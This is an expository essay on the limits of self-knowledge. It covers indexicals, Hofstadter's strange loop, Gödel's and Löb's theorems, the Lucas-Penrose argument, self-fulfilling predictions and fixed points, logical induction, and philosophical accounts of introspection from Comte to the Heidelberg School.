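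A system can also have its complete text without understanding it. Nearly every cell in Ruth's body contains her genome, but she can't recite any of it. Even if a program can analyse its text, Rice's theorem rules out a general method for working out from that text what the program will do. Szangolies adds that a program which prints "Socrates is mortal" does not thereby believe it, and that access to one's own source code is not self-knowledge.

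He also argues that a physical system determines at most the structure of the computation it performs. His example is a box with four switches and three lamps. If each pair of switches is read as a binary number from 0 to 3, with up meaning 1, the lamps show the sum, with lit meaning 1. If someone reads down and dark as 1 instead, the same box adds the two numbers and then adds 1, so inputs of 2 and 3 give 6. A complete wiring diagram fits both readings.

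### Knowing that the description is of oneself

Someone can understand a true description of themselves without realising that it describes them. In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, Perry recalls pushing his cart along a trail of spilt sugar in a supermarket, hoping to warn the shopper whose bag was leaking. Each time he circled the aisles he found more sugar, until he realised that the bag was in his own cart. He had been right that the shopper with the leaking bag was making a mess, but he had looked for somebody else because he didn't know that he was that shopper.

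A more detailed description of the shopper making the mess would not have helped Perry. Anderson and Perlis, in *The roots of self-awareness*, consider the belief that the only bearded philosopher in the market is making the mess. It would make Perry check his own cart only if he also believed that he was the only bearded philosopher there. The same is true of a complete description. Ruth could read a full account of her own brain, labelled "Subject 14", and learn that Subject 14 urgently needs a doctor, without thinking of calling one for herself.

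Indexicals are words such as "I", "here" and "now", whose reference depends on who uses them, where and when. Perry called the "I" in "I am making a mess" essential, because no description can replace it and still explain why he stopped. Anderson and Perlis think the word matters less than the job it does. They imagine a robot, JP-B4, that is leaking oil and has a rule to find any leaking robot, grab it and tow it to the repair shop. If its memory contains "I am leaking oil", JP-B4 may search for a robot called "I" and fail to find one. Its designers could instead add a special case that makes the machine drive itself to the shop whenever the leaking robot is "JP-B4". The belief "JP-B4 is leaking oil" then has the right effect, because the special case connects that name to the robot's own wheels.

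Anderson and Perlis draw here on Millikan, who denied in *The Myth of the Essential Indexical* (1990) that acting generally requires taking account of how an indexical relates to what it refers to. In *Are There Essential Indexicals?* (2022), Perry maintains that there are, in the sense he intended. The two disagree less than their titles suggest, because Perry, as Anderson and Perlis report, thought indexicals essential for expressing certain thoughts and never claimed that people need them to have those thoughts.

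If Anderson and Perlis are right, a system doesn't have to discover which object it is before it can know anything about itself. A location sensor can deliver its readings under the name "JP-B4", so the system doesn't have to work out whose location they give. Hunger seems to work similarly, since Ruth doesn't feel hungry and then have to work out who is hungry. Kleene's programs also get their self-reference from the way they are built. The text that the factorial program fetches has no label marking it as the program's own, but the construction guarantees that the program fetches its own text. A program that came across its own text in a library of thousands would lack that guarantee and, like Perry in the supermarket, might not recognize itself.

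### Hofstadter's loop

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter thinks a self consists of self-representation. According to Science News' *Self as Symbol* (2012), he holds that a brain sorts what it perceives into categories, which he calls symbols, and that one of these symbols comes to represent the system itself. A person acts, sees what happens, revises this self-symbol and then acts on the revised version. He calls this a strange loop because it passes through different levels of abstraction and returns to where it started. The self-symbol has no access to nerve cells, much as a map of Texas shows none of the grass. It is therefore a very incomplete self-model, but the person uses it constantly, whereas a quine contains its full text but may do nothing with it except print it.

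Hofstadter, whose work draws heavily on Gödel's incompleteness theorem, sees "no Goedelian obstacle" to an eventual understanding of minds, according to a passage in Rutgers University's *Lecture 6 Quotes*. He thinks people could learn how brains work in general, as they have with car engines, but that understanding any single brain in every detail, let alone one's own, is a very different project. Hayek made a similar distinction, although Hofstadter offers no proof that the harder project must fail.

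Hofstadter does expect gaps in what a system can report about itself. In one of his examples, a robot has to choose left or right. Its self-symbol influences the choice but cannot follow all the processes involved, so the robot cannot say where its decision came from. Hofstadter thinks this mixture of self-knowledge and ignorance produces the feeling of free will.

Self-reference creates a paradox only when combined with something else, such as a sentence denying its own truth. "This sentence has five words" refers to itself and is true, and Kleene's programs refer to themselves and run normally. Science News suggests that self-reference leaves consciousness with unanswerable questions, like the paradoxical sentence "This sentence cannot be true", but that sentence also denies its own truth.

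The main objection to Hofstadter is that self-reference is too easy to produce to explain a self. A quine, a program that prints its own code, can be two lines long, and nobody supposes that it is conscious. *Search the soul, boggle the mind* (2007), a review in Times Higher Education, complained that little in Hofstadter's book on strange loops seemed to concern consciousness or the self. Hofstadter can answer that the loop must also involve perceiving and categorising, which the feedback loop between a microphone and a loudspeaker does not. This distinguishes brains from quines, but it doesn't explain why a system with a rich self-symbol should feel anything. When Hofstadter calls people "mirages that perceive themselves", he takes the perceiving for granted. The objection is about consciousness, so a self-symbol could still give a system useful knowledge of its states and behaviour.

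### Von Neumann's machine in the mind

Szangolies tries to use von Neumann's construction to explain how a mind can represent anything. Suppose that seeing an apple means having a picture of it in the head. Something in the head has to use the picture, and if it does so through another picture, the explanation never ends. A mental state that represented itself would need no separate viewer, but it would apparently also have to represent the fact that it represents itself, and so on, as with Royce's map.

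He proposes that a pattern of brain activity plays the part of von Neumann's machine. Before the pattern copies itself, the senses alter its description, so the next copy includes a new component that carries information about the apple. Each copy has its own description, which it can use to reason about itself, including the new component. It might prove, for instance, that a certain grabbing movement will get food. Because the pattern that carries the information also uses it, no inner viewer has to look at a picture.

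A pattern of this kind represents itself first, so Szangolies still has to explain how it can be about something else, such as an apple. In an earlier version of the theory, the pattern was about whatever its actions were directed at. In 2021 he relied instead on intrinsic properties, which a thing has in itself, apart from its structure and its relations with other things. He suggests that the self-referring pattern has access to its own intrinsic properties, and that these connect its symbols to the world. Von Neumann's machine does not obviously support this idea, because it only copies a description and builds from it, and the description specifies only how the parts are arranged.

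## What a system can prove and predict about itself

A program that has its own complete text may still be unable to prove quite simple things about itself. The best-known examples come from logic, where a set of rules for proving statements about numbers cannot prove that it will never contradict itself. A system faces a similar difficulty in predicting its own behaviour, because the prediction can change what the system does.

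### Gödel's two theorems

A formal system consists of starting statements, called axioms, and rules for deriving further statements from them. A machine must be able to check whether a statement is an axiom and whether each step of a proof follows the rules. The system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. It is complete if it proves one or the other for every statement in its language.

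In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel published two theorems about such systems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* states the first as J. Barkley Rosser improved it in 1936: any consistent formal system that can do a certain amount of arithmetic is incomplete. The arithmetic has to include both addition and multiplication of whole numbers. Addition alone has a complete theory, and so does Euclid's geometry in its modern logical form.

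Gödel turned claims about proofs into claims about numbers by giving every statement and every proof a code number. "The system proves *A*" then becomes an arithmetical claim that a number of a certain kind exists. Write it as Prov(*A*). With a trick much like the quoted template in a self-printing program, Gödel constructed a statement *G* for which the system, *F*, proves

*G* ↔ not Prov(*G*).

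So *G* is true exactly when *F* does not prove it. Suppose *F* did prove *G*. *F* can carry out the calculation that checks a proof, so it would also prove Prov(*G*). But *G* is equivalent to "not Prov(*G*)", so *F* would have proved a contradiction. Therefore, if *F* is consistent, it does not prove *G*, and *G* is true. Gödel needed a slightly stronger assumption than consistency to show that *F* does not prove the negation of *G* either. Rosser needed only consistency because he used a different statement.

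The second theorem is that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. An inconsistent system proves every statement, so *F* is consistent as long as it does not prove 0 = 1. Con(*F*) is the statement that *F* does not prove 0 = 1. The last paragraph showed that *G* is true if *F* is consistent. If *F* includes a little more arithmetic, this argument can be carried out within *F*, so *F* proves "if Con(*F*), then *G*". If *F* also proved Con(*F*), it would prove *G*, which it can do only if it is inconsistent.

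This theorem depends on how the system expresses the idea of proof. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb gave what became the standard conditions:

- If *F* proves *A*, then *F* proves Prov(*A*).
- *F* can prove that it has this ability, so it proves "if Prov(*A*), then Prov(Prov(*A*))".
- *F* proves that if it proves both *A* and "if *A*, then *B*", it also proves *B*.

Rosser used a definition that breaks these conditions. He counted a proof of *A* only if no proof of its negation had a smaller code number. In a consistent system this makes no difference to what counts as proved, yet such a system can prove that it is consistent in Rosser's sense. This proof gives little assurance, because the definition excludes any proof that conflicts with one that has a smaller code number.

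### Löb's theorem

Con(*F*) means only that *F* does not prove one particular falsehood. A stronger claim is that everything *F* proves is true, or "if Prov(*A*), then *A*" for every statement *A*. Löb showed that, under the conditions above, if *F* proves "if Prov(*A*), then *A*", then *F* proves *A* itself. If *F* proved the stronger claim for every *A*, it would therefore prove every statement and be inconsistent.

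The proof uses a statement *L* that *F* can prove equivalent to "if Prov(*L*), then *A*". Suppose that *F* endorses its proofs of *A*.

1. *F* can reason that if it proves *L*, it also proves "if Prov(*L*), then *A*", because the two are equivalent. It would prove Prov(*L*) as well, and so it would prove *A*. Hence *F* proves "if Prov(*L*), then Prov(*A*)".
2. *F* endorses its proofs of *A*, so it also proves "if Prov(*L*), then *A*".
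3. That statement is equivalent to *L*, so *F* proves *L*, and therefore Prov(*L*).
4. From steps 2 and 3, *F* proves *A*.

By Löb's theorem, a system *F* can prove "if S is provable in *F*, then S" only if it can prove S itself. If *F* could prove this for every statement, it could prove it for 0 = 1, and would therefore prove 0 = 1. Gödel's second theorem is the special case where S is 0 = 1, because "if 0 = 1 is provable in *F*, then 0 = 1" is equivalent to Con(*F*), the statement that *F* is consistent.

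Someone who trusts *F* can add Con(*F*) to it as a new axiom. The new system proves that *F* is consistent, but it cannot prove its own consistency.

### Lucas's argument that minds exceed machines

The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (1961) that no machine could be an adequate model of a human mind. Every machine that proves theorems corresponds to a formal system whose theorems are the machine's output. So for any consistent machine that can do simple arithmetic, there is a true statement *G* that the machine cannot prove. Lucas held that a person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that *G* is true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* notes that this argument would refute the influential theory that the mind is a computer. The physicist Roger Penrose developed similar arguments from 1989 onwards.

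But *G* is true only if the machine is consistent. Gödel's reasoning establishes "if Con(*F*), then *G*", and the machine can prove that too. In *God, the Devil, and Gödel* (2003, first published in 1967), Benacerraf calls the machine Maud and points out that she can carry out Gödel's argument on herself. To do better than Maud, Lucas has to know that she is consistent. If she is a model of his own mind, he has to know that he is consistent himself.

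People often hold contradictory beliefs and go on thinking. This counts against Lucas's view that a mind can reasonably assert its own consistency because thought would otherwise be impossible. Experts can also miss contradictions in their own work. In 1902 Bertrand Russell found one in the axioms from which the logician Gottlob Frege had derived arithmetic, when the second volume of Frege's work was already at the printer.

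Lucas also imagined a contest in which an opponent proposes a machine as a model of the mind and Lucas finds a true statement that the machine cannot prove. The opponent may then improve the machine, and Lucas gets another turn. Benacerraf replies that even if Lucas won every round, he would have beaten only the machines that a human opponent could devise, and a machine might beat those as well. Most logicians who have written on Lucas's argument reject it, including Raatikainen, who traces the objections back to Gödel and Alan Turing.

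### Whether a machine could know which machine it is

Benacerraf then looked for what does follow from Gödel's theorems. Suppose Ruth is an idealised mathematician who can prove only true things and can prove this about herself. Let *W* be a program for a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, and suppose that three things hold:

- Ruth can prove that *W* is capable of ordinary arithmetic.
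- Ruth can prove that she is able to prove everything *W* proves.
- *W* proves everything that Ruth can prove.

Ruth can then argue that *W* is consistent, since it proves only things that she can prove, and those are all true. By the third assumption, *W* also proves that it is consistent. But a system that proves its own consistency is inconsistent, so *W* proves falsehoods. Ruth can then prove them too, which contradicts the claim that everything she can prove is true. So no program can satisfy all three assumptions.

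Lucas would reject the third claim and conclude that Ruth can prove more than any machine. Benacerraf points out that one of the other two might be false instead. Ruth may be a machine whose program is so complicated that she cannot prove the necessary facts about it. In his words, "if I am a Turing machine, then perhaps I cannot ascertain which one". In *Satan stultified*, his reply to Benacerraf, Lucas (2003) accepted that his argument needs philosophical premises as well as mathematical ones.

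Ruth would be equally unable to prove these facts about another machine with the same program, even if she never suspected any connection with herself. Her difficulty is therefore different from that of Perry, who didn't realise that the torn sugar bag was his own. To construct a machine's Gödel statement, she also needs its program in a form she can read. If she could only watch the output of a sealed box, she might never work out what program it was running.

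Schwarz thinks that arguments of this kind wrongly assume that people can reason coherently about their own mathematical beliefs. His example is the paradox of the knower, which in everyday terms concerns the sentence "Nobody knows this sentence". If somebody knew it, it would be true, and so nobody would know it. That proves the sentence, but anyone who follows the proof seems to know it. This contradiction arises without assuming that minds are machines, so the problem in Ruth's case may come from her ability to prove that everything she can prove is true.

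Earlier proofs that an idealised machine cannot know its own program all assumed, in some form, that the machine knows that whatever it knows is true. In *A machine that knows its own code*, Alexander (2013) dropped this assumption and constructed a machine that does know its own program.

The word "ascertain" also matters. Shapiro explains in *The Lucas-Penrose Thesis* (2006) that the conclusion concerns mathematical proof, and that a person could still have very good evidence of being a particular machine. Ruth could get such evidence from scans and experiments, the source of most of what anyone knows about brains. Gödel made much the same point in a 1951 lecture. According to Fano and Graziani's *Gödel and the fundamental incompleteness of human self-knowledge* (2011), he added that a mind unable to understand itself in this way might mistake its inability for "boundlessness or inexhaustibility".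 If so, a machine that did not know its own program might find Lucas's argument convincing.

### Why Gödel's theorems do not rule out self-understanding

Gödel's theorems, which people sometimes cite as showing that no mind can understand itself, concern what a formal system can derive from its axioms. It is far from clear that a person's beliefs form such a system, since they change from day to day, conflict, and get much of their support from observation. Even if Ruth's arithmetical beliefs did form a consistent system, the theorems would imply only that she could not settle certain questions about numbers by derivation within it. That would not affect whether she can tell that she is tired or find out why she turned down the bank.

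Gödel's theorem still allows a system's consistency to be established from outside, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that for many systems this can be done conclusively. But the outside system must be able to prove something that *F* cannot. If it proved only what *F* proves, it could not prove that *F* is consistent, because *F* would then prove its own consistency, which the theorem rules out. In this respect the theorem isn't specifically about self-knowledge, since the same limit applies to any system that proves no more than *F*.

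### A machine that does the opposite

Suppose a machine has to print "porridge" or "prunes" at seven o'clock to predict which it will choose at eight. If it then reads its prediction and chooses the other one, the prediction is always wrong. A faster processor or better knowledge of its own wiring would not help. Wolpert's proof about inference devices relies on the same reversal.

A programmer could write such a machine in a few lines. It may be completely deterministic, and an observer who does not tell it the prediction can easily predict what it will do. If its program prints "porridge" whenever it cannot find a correct answer, the observer will predict prunes.

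The machine could even predict prunes itself, in a separate file. Only the printed prediction triggers the reversal, so the one in the file can be correct. Correct self-prediction becomes impossible only if the machine reverses every prediction it makes, wherever it stores it. If a machine instead always did what it had predicted, either prediction would come true, because the prediction would determine what it had for breakfast.

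A program can fail to predict itself by simulation even when it isn't built to do the opposite of what it predicts. If it predicts its behaviour by running its own text, the simulated program will also begin by running its own text, and so on without end. Some programs, such as the quine that checks its text for a question mark, avoid this because they can predict the result without simulating every step.

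### Popper and MacKay

The philosopher Karl Popper argued in 1950 that no physical predicting machine can fully predict its own future states, even under classical physics. According to Fink's *Indeterminacy of a Free Choice*, Popper inferred that such a machine cannot calculate how it will disturb the things around it. The disturbance hardly matters when the machine predicts a planet's orbit, but another predicting machine is built to amplify weak influences, including those of the first. A machine that could predict other predicting machines would therefore have to stay outside their "society".

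In one of Popper's arguments, which borrows from Gödel, a machine has to predict whether it will later be able to answer a question about the consistency of its own information. But an engineer could build a machine that responds to every mathematical question with an error message, which would be easy to predict. The argument therefore doesn't apply to every machine that predicts its own physical behaviour.

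The brain scientist Donald MacKay, in *Need Human Choice Imply Physical Indeterminateness?*, credits Popper with the basic point and applies it to human choice. Suppose an observer knows every detail of someone's brain and has unlimited power to calculate. The observer works out that the person will choose porridge, writes this down and shows it to them. Reading the note changes the person's brain, so it is no longer in the state the observer calculated from. If the observer allows for the effect of the note, they will write a different note, which will have a different effect. MacKay concludes that the observer would face an endless regress.

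MacKay did not think this required any break in physical cause and effect. The observer could still predict the choice correctly, as long as the person wasn't told the prediction. MacKay used this contrast to distinguish voluntary actions from involuntary ones such as sneezes, which an observer can predict shortly beforehand even if the person is told.

### Predictions that allow for their own effect

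An endless series of corrections can still lead to a definite answer. Suppose that, if a forecaster announces a turnout of *x* per cent in an election, the actual turnout will be 80 − 0.5*x* per cent, because a high forecast makes people think their votes are not needed. Announcing 80 produces a turnout of 40. Announcing 40 produces 60, announcing 60 produces 50, and announcing 50 produces 55. The results close in on the value that solves

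*x* = 80 − 0.5*x*.

The solution is 80 ÷ 1.5, or about 53.3. If the forecaster announces that 53.3 per cent of voters will turn out, 53.3 per cent do. A value that the process returns unchanged is called a fixed point.

In separate papers published in 1954, Herbert Simon and the team of Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani responded to doubts that social events could be predicted publicly. They showed that a correct public forecast exists whenever the outcome lies within fixed limits and changes continuously with the forecast. For example, actual turnout cannot be below a forecast of 0% or above a forecast of 100%. As the forecast rises from 0% to 100%, actual turnout minus the forecast therefore goes from zero or above to zero or below. If this difference never jumps, it must be zero for at least one forecast, and that forecast is correct.

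A fixed point can exist even if repeated corrections never settle on it. If announcing a forecast of *x* percent leads to a turnout of 100 − *x* percent, a forecaster who starts at 80 and keeps correcting will alternate between 80 and 20 forever, even though a forecast of 50 would be right.

Fink makes the same kind of reply to Popper and MacKay, although he calls his reply a fallible intuition. He suggests that a prediction can include its own effect on the person who hears it, as long as someone can solve the resulting equations. The 1954 theorem supports him where the effect is continuous, but it guarantees only that a correct forecast exists. To find that forecast, the forecaster has to know how people will react.

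### Predictions that a person may reject

MacKay later gave an argument that the existence of fixed points does not refute. He granted that the observer might adjust a description of someone's brain so that it would be accurate if the person believed it. But if the person did not believe it, their brain would be in a different state and the description would be false, so they would not be mistaken in rejecting it. In *Scientific Beliefs about Oneself*, MacKay (1970) contrasts this description with the predicted date of an eclipse, which anyone who accepts the astronomers' data and theory is logically bound to accept.

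The philosopher John Thorp objected that a computer could give people adjusted predictions that they would be right to believe. Tinker replies in *God's Foreknowledge and Prophecy* that MacKay agreed, but was asking whether people would be wrong not to believe such predictions.

The two questions come apart when someone tells Ruth, before she decides, "You will take the publisher's job":

| If Ruth believes the prediction | If she rejects it | What she should make of it |
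|---|---|---|
| She takes the job | She takes the job | She is right to believe it and wrong to reject it |
| She takes the job | She declines | She is right to believe it, but also right to reject it |
| She declines | She takes the job | She is wrong either way |
| She declines | She declines | She is wrong to believe it and right to reject it |

A prediction is a fixed point if it is true when Ruth believes it, which holds in the first two rows. MacKay's test is stricter, and only the first row passes it. A complete description of Ruth's brain can never pass, because it would have to include whether she believed the description.

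A prediction that covers only her choice can meet this condition. MacKay thought that only involuntary actions could be predicted in this way, but Ruth might take the job in either case because it is plainly the better one, and that would not make her decision involuntary. Tinker discusses a story in which a young man, Osmo, finds a book that correctly describes the rest of his life, including his death in a plane crash, which he does everything he can to prevent. Ruth's case is different because her reasons determine what she does, while Osmo's efforts don't affect what happens to him.

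MacKay also concluded that a description of the person's brain may be true for the observer without being true for the person. A simpler account is that the description is true for everyone, but the person cannot know it at the time. For example, a friend may know that Ruth has no beliefs about her spleen, but Ruth cannot believe this without making it false. She can still learn afterwards that it was true. Fink similarly treats what the person lacks as ordinary ignorance.

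MacKay's *Machines, Brains, and Persons* (1985) extends the argument to conversation. When two people talk, each forms a picture of what the other is thinking, so a complete description of either includes details that depend on both. Neither would then be bound to accept any complete description of their immediate future. As with Ruth, more limited predictions remain possible, such as that they will still be arguing at midnight.

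### When no fixed point exists

If turnout changes abruptly as the forecast rises, there may be no fixed point, meaning no forecast that comes true. Suppose 60 per cent of people vote when the forecast is below 50 per cent, and 40 per cent vote otherwise. Every forecast below 50 per cent is then too low, and every other forecast is too high. The breakfast machine has the same problem because it can make only two predictions.

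A prediction can also be a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose the machine announces a probability *p* that it will choose porridge, then uses a random device to choose porridge with probability 1 − *p*. Announcing one half is then correct, because 1 − *p* is also one half.

This works because the machine's behaviour changes gradually with the announcement. A different machine might choose porridge whenever *p* is below one half and prunes otherwise. The true probability of porridge is then always 1 or 0, and no announcement matches it. Over many mornings, the machine can still keep its announcements close to the actual frequency by picking at random between 0.49 and 0.50. It will have porridge on about half of those mornings, although it always has porridge when it announces 0.49.

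### Logical induction

*Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, describes a reasoner that forms approximate beliefs of this kind about its own beliefs. It assigns probabilities to mathematical statements it has not yet proved or refuted. For example, it might assign 10 per cent to the claim that a very distant digit of pi is a 7.

"Logical Induction" treats the probabilities a reasoner assigns to mathematical statements as prices in a market. A share in a statement pays one dollar if the statement is true, so a price of 70 cents corresponds to a probability of 0.7. Every day the reasoner sets new prices, while a separate process proves theorems. The traders are all the computer programs that can work out their trades reasonably quickly. The reasoner counts as a logical inductor if no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

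Garrabrant and colleagues showed how to build one. Each trader's orders must change continuously with the prices, which lets the reasoner find prices at which the traders as a group can gain almost nothing. Such prices exist by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which generalizes the argument about turnout. The method is much too slow for practical use.

Gödel's theorems apply to the theorems the reasoner works from, but the reasoner can still be confident in statements it hasn't proved. Over time it becomes nearly certain that no proof below a given length will reach a contradiction, even if that length grows extremely fast from day to day. Its confidence that no proof of any length reaches a contradiction never approaches 1, because it can't prove that statement.

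The reasoner follows a definite procedure, so claims about its prices are themselves mathematical statements, and traders can bet on them. Let P*ₙ*(*φ*) be its probability for a statement *φ* on day *n*. For any range from *a* to *b*, it also has a probability for the claim "P*ₙ*(*φ*) is between *a* and *b*". The introspection theorem says how accurate that second probability is. It uses a margin *δₙ* that shrinks towards zero over time, and guarantees an error bound *εₙ* that also shrinks towards zero:

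- If P*ₙ*(*φ*) is inside the range by more than *δₙ*, the reasoner gives the claim a probability above 1 − *εₙ*.
- If P*ₙ*(*φ*) is outside the range by more than *δₙ*, the reasoner gives the claim a probability below *εₙ*.

The statement and the range may change from day to day, as long as a reasonably fast program can generate them. Suppose the range is 0.6 to 0.8 and the margin has shrunk to 0.01. If the reasoner's probability for *φ* is 0.7, it will be nearly certain that this probability is in the range, and if the probability is 0.85, it will be nearly certain that it is not. If the probability is 0.795, the theorem guarantees nothing, because the value is within 0.01 of the edge.

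If the reasoner kept making large mistakes about its own prices, a trader could look at the prices, bet against the mistakes and collect once someone had checked the calculation. The theorem allows a margin at the edge of a range because traders can't switch abruptly from buying to selling there. It gives no rate at which the errors shrink, so it guarantees nothing about any particular early day. It covers only one kind of present state, the reasoner's probabilities, and not why the reasoner has them.

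If the reasoner knew its own probabilities exactly, it would run into a contradiction. Consider a statement *χ* that is true exactly when the reasoner's probability for *χ* today is below 0.8. If the reasoner knew that its probability was below 0.8, it would be certain of *χ* and raise the probability to 1. If it knew that the probability was 0.8 or more, it would be certain that *χ* was false and lower the probability to 0. The stubborn breakfast machine raises the same problem, with a threshold of one half instead of 0.8.

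A logical inductor's probability for *χ* instead approaches 0.8 as the days pass. A long enough calculation would show whether the value on a given day is slightly below 0.8, but the inductor doesn't have that result at the time, and it assigns a probability of about 0.8 to the value being below 0.8.

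## The case that the observing mind always escapes its own view

The theorems about proof and prediction do not rule out Ruth noticing what is going on in her own mind. Some philosophers have argued that she cannot do even that, at least while it is going on. They think that whatever does the observing can never be among the things it observes, no matter how much a mind can store or prove.

### Comte and the memory of a moment ago

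Auguste Comte gave the argument its best-known form in 1830, in a passage that William James quotes at length in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890). Comte held that the organ that observes must be different from the organ it observes. He allowed that people can observe their passions, because he believed that the passions have their own organs, although someone in the grip of a strong passion is in no condition to observe anything. But to observe reasoning, the organ that reasons would have to observe itself, and Comte held that a thinker cannot split in two. He mocked philosophers who tried to observe their minds by shutting out every sensation and stopping all mental work, since this left them no mental activity to observe.

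Comte's argument assumes that reasoning has a single organ, which cannot also observe itself. If several parts of the brain take part in reasoning, one might register what another is doing, which is how Comte explained the observation of passions. John Stuart Mill replied that people can attend to several things at once, though less well than to one. He also objected to Comte's alternative, phrenology, because its attempt to match mental faculties with regions of the brain required observing both.

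Mill's main answer was that people can study a mental act through memory, the moment after it happens. After Ruth adds up a bill in her head, she can recall that she added the tens first, so she doesn't have to observe herself while she is adding.

James thought Mill was right about how people learn about their minds, but he accepted Comte's premise. James held that no mental state is its own object while it is present, so a feeling must be past before anyone can name or judge it. When Ruth says "I feel tired", she is in the state of saying that she feels tired, and saying so weakens the tiredness somewhat. The philosopher Franz Brentano had claimed that inner states are exactly as they appear to the person having them. James replied that if having feelings were enough to make someone a psychologist, babies would be infallible psychologists. A psychologist must also name and compare feelings,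 and can make mistakes in doing so.

Relying on memory therefore means accepting that introspection is fallible. Memories fade and change, and Ruth cannot return to the original feeling to check her memory of it. She also cannot recall what left no trace. But someone who saw a car crash is in much the same position, and James concluded that introspection is difficult and fallible in the way that all observation is. The only safeguard he saw was for later knowledge to correct earlier reports. He described German experimenters who collected many reports and averaged them, so that the uncertainty of any single report mattered less.

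The delay matters less when a state lasts longer. Ruth's tiredness lasts for hours, so remembering how she felt a second ago gives her a good idea of how she feels now. But James doubted that anyone could be sure of even the order of very rapid feelings.

### The comment that leaves itself out

Gilbert Ryle (1949), in *The Concept of Mind*, also thought that much of what people call introspection is memory. He argued that to observe a thought while having it, a person would have to attend to two things at once. Even if people can do this, there must be a limit to how many acts of attention they can perform together, and at that limit they could not also observe the observation. Memory avoids this problem because people can think about a state of mind after it has passed. Nobody can calmly examine their own panic while panicking, yet people know as much about panic as about other states of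 mind.

Memory still leaves something out. Ryle explained this gap with the idea of a higher-order act, an act that concerns another act. A critic may review a book, and a second critic may review that review, but the second review does not review itself. A singing teacher can mock a pupil by mimicking each word the pupil sings. If he tries to mock his own singing this way, each piece of mimicry is another word to mimic, so he never gets past the first word of the song. Similarly, when Ruth comments on herself, her comment leaves out the act of making it. Ryle wrote that self-commentary is condemned to "eternal penultimacy". He thought this explained why people feel they could fully describe the person they were yesterday but not the person they are today.

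It is tempting to infer that some part of the self always stays hidden, but that confuses two claims:

- On every day, there is some act that the diary does not yet record.
- There is some act that the diary does not record on any day.

A diarist who always writes about the previous entry makes the first claim true and the second false. Tuesday's entry describes the writing of Monday's, and Wednesday's describes the writing of Tuesday's, so one act of writing is always missing, but it is a different one each day. Similarly, nobody can write down all the whole numbers, but someone could write down any particular one. Ryle himself concluded that whatever one comment leaves out may be the subject of the next. When the diarist dies, no later entry describes the last one, but it is of the same kind as the others, and a biographer can describe it.

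Ryle went too far in claiming that no performance can be about itself. A word cannot parody itself, but a map can include itself with a short note, and a diarist can write "I wrote this entry in bed with a cold", which describes the writing of that entry. The diarist can only guess, though, at facts that are not settled until the entry is finished, such as how long it took to write.

The philosopher David Hume reported that whenever he looked inside for himself, he found only some perception, of heat or cold, love or hatred. Bermúdez (2026), in *Self, inner speech, rationality and explanation*, argues that this follows from the general fact that a mental act is not its own object, and so is not a deep fact about the self. Someone who introspects doesn't find the introspecting subject, just as someone who looks at a rock doesn't see their own act of seeing. He adds that people constantly perceive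 themselves in other ways. They feel the position of their limbs from the inside, and they can tell how they are moving from the way the scene flows past them as they walk. If he is right, what Hume failed to find by introspection was an ordinary person whom he could perceive by other means.

### Knowing that it is me

Ryle's reviewer and diarist already know whose acts they are describing. In the 1790s the German philosopher Johann Gottlieb Fichte asked where such knowledge could come from. Dieter Henrich revived the question in his 1966 essay *Fichte's Original Insight* (translated into Portuguese by Gaspar and Santoro, 2021, in *Revista de Estud(i)os sobre Fichte*). The essay criticizes the reflection theory of self-consciousness, which Henrich attributes to philosophers from Descartes to Kant. On this theory, a subject becomes conscious of itself by turning its attention from other things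 back to itself.

Henrich argues that it is circular to explain self-consciousness as a subject turning round to find itself. If the subject is already conscious of itself before it turns, the theory assumes what it was supposed to explain. If it is not, it cannot find a self-conscious subject when it turns, because the subject it finds is supposed to be itself.

He finds a further circle in the way the subject recognises itself. Dews (2025), in *Commemorating Dieter Henrich*, illustrates it with a security monitor in a shop. Suppose Ruth glances at the screen and sees a woman in a green coat. She can tell that the woman is herself if she knows that she is wearing a green coat. She may know this from looking down, but then she has to know that the body she sees is her own. Each time she recognises herself by some feature, she relies on already knowing that the feature is hers. If all her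 self-knowledge came from recognition, she could never have gained the first piece of it. Somebody else could not supply it by telling her, because she would still have to know that they were talking about her.

Sá Pereira (2021), in *Fichte's Original Insight Reviewed*, presents a dilemma for the view that reflection explains self-knowledge. When Ruth reflects on herself, she can know that she is the object of her reflection only if she knows that she is the one reflecting. If she learns this by reflecting again, the second act of reflection requires a third, and so on without end. If she knows it without reflecting, then reflection does not explain her self-knowledge.

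Of Henrich's two circles, the one about recognition is more convincing. The other is weaker because a child might become self-conscious for the first time by reflecting and still be the same child, just as a woman who marries at noon is the same woman who was unmarried at eleven. Henrich can reply that the child must also know that she is the same child, but that reply depends on the circle about recognition. Schick (2021), in *From Being Reflexive to Absolute Reflection*, interprets Fichte's own account as a modified reflection theory and defends it against Henrich's objections.

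Even if both circles are real, they do not prevent people from understanding themselves. Henrich's argument is about where self-consciousness comes from, and it takes for granted that people have it. Zahavi (2007), in *The Heidelberg School and the Limits of Reflection*, points out that the argument's defenders do not generally deny that people can reflect on themselves. They hold that anyone who does so must already have been aware of themselves in a more basic way. This is almost the opposite of Bierce's joke about the mind that fails to discover its own nature, because on Henrich's view a mind has to know something about itself before it starts to look.

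### Self-awareness before reflection

Fichte tried to describe this basic awareness by saying that the "I" posits itself, meaning roughly that it comes into being in the act of being aware of itself. Critics asked how anything could perform an act before it existed. According to Dews, Fichte eventually described the self as an activity in which an eye is implanted. This image combines an activity with awareness of that activity but does not explain how the two fit together.

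Henrich and several colleagues, known as the Heidelberg School, proposed that every conscious experience includes an awareness of itself, whether or not anyone reflects on it. When Ruth tastes coffee, she is aware of tasting it without having a separate thought about tasting it. This awareness has no observer separate from the thing observed, so Ruth has nothing to recognise.

According to the main rival, the higher-order theory, a mental state is conscious because another state of the same mind represents it. Zahavi objects that it is unclear why one unconscious state would make another conscious, or how it could recognise the other as part of the same mind. Peter Carruthers, who supports the theory, accepts that his version implies that most animals and young infants have no conscious experiences.

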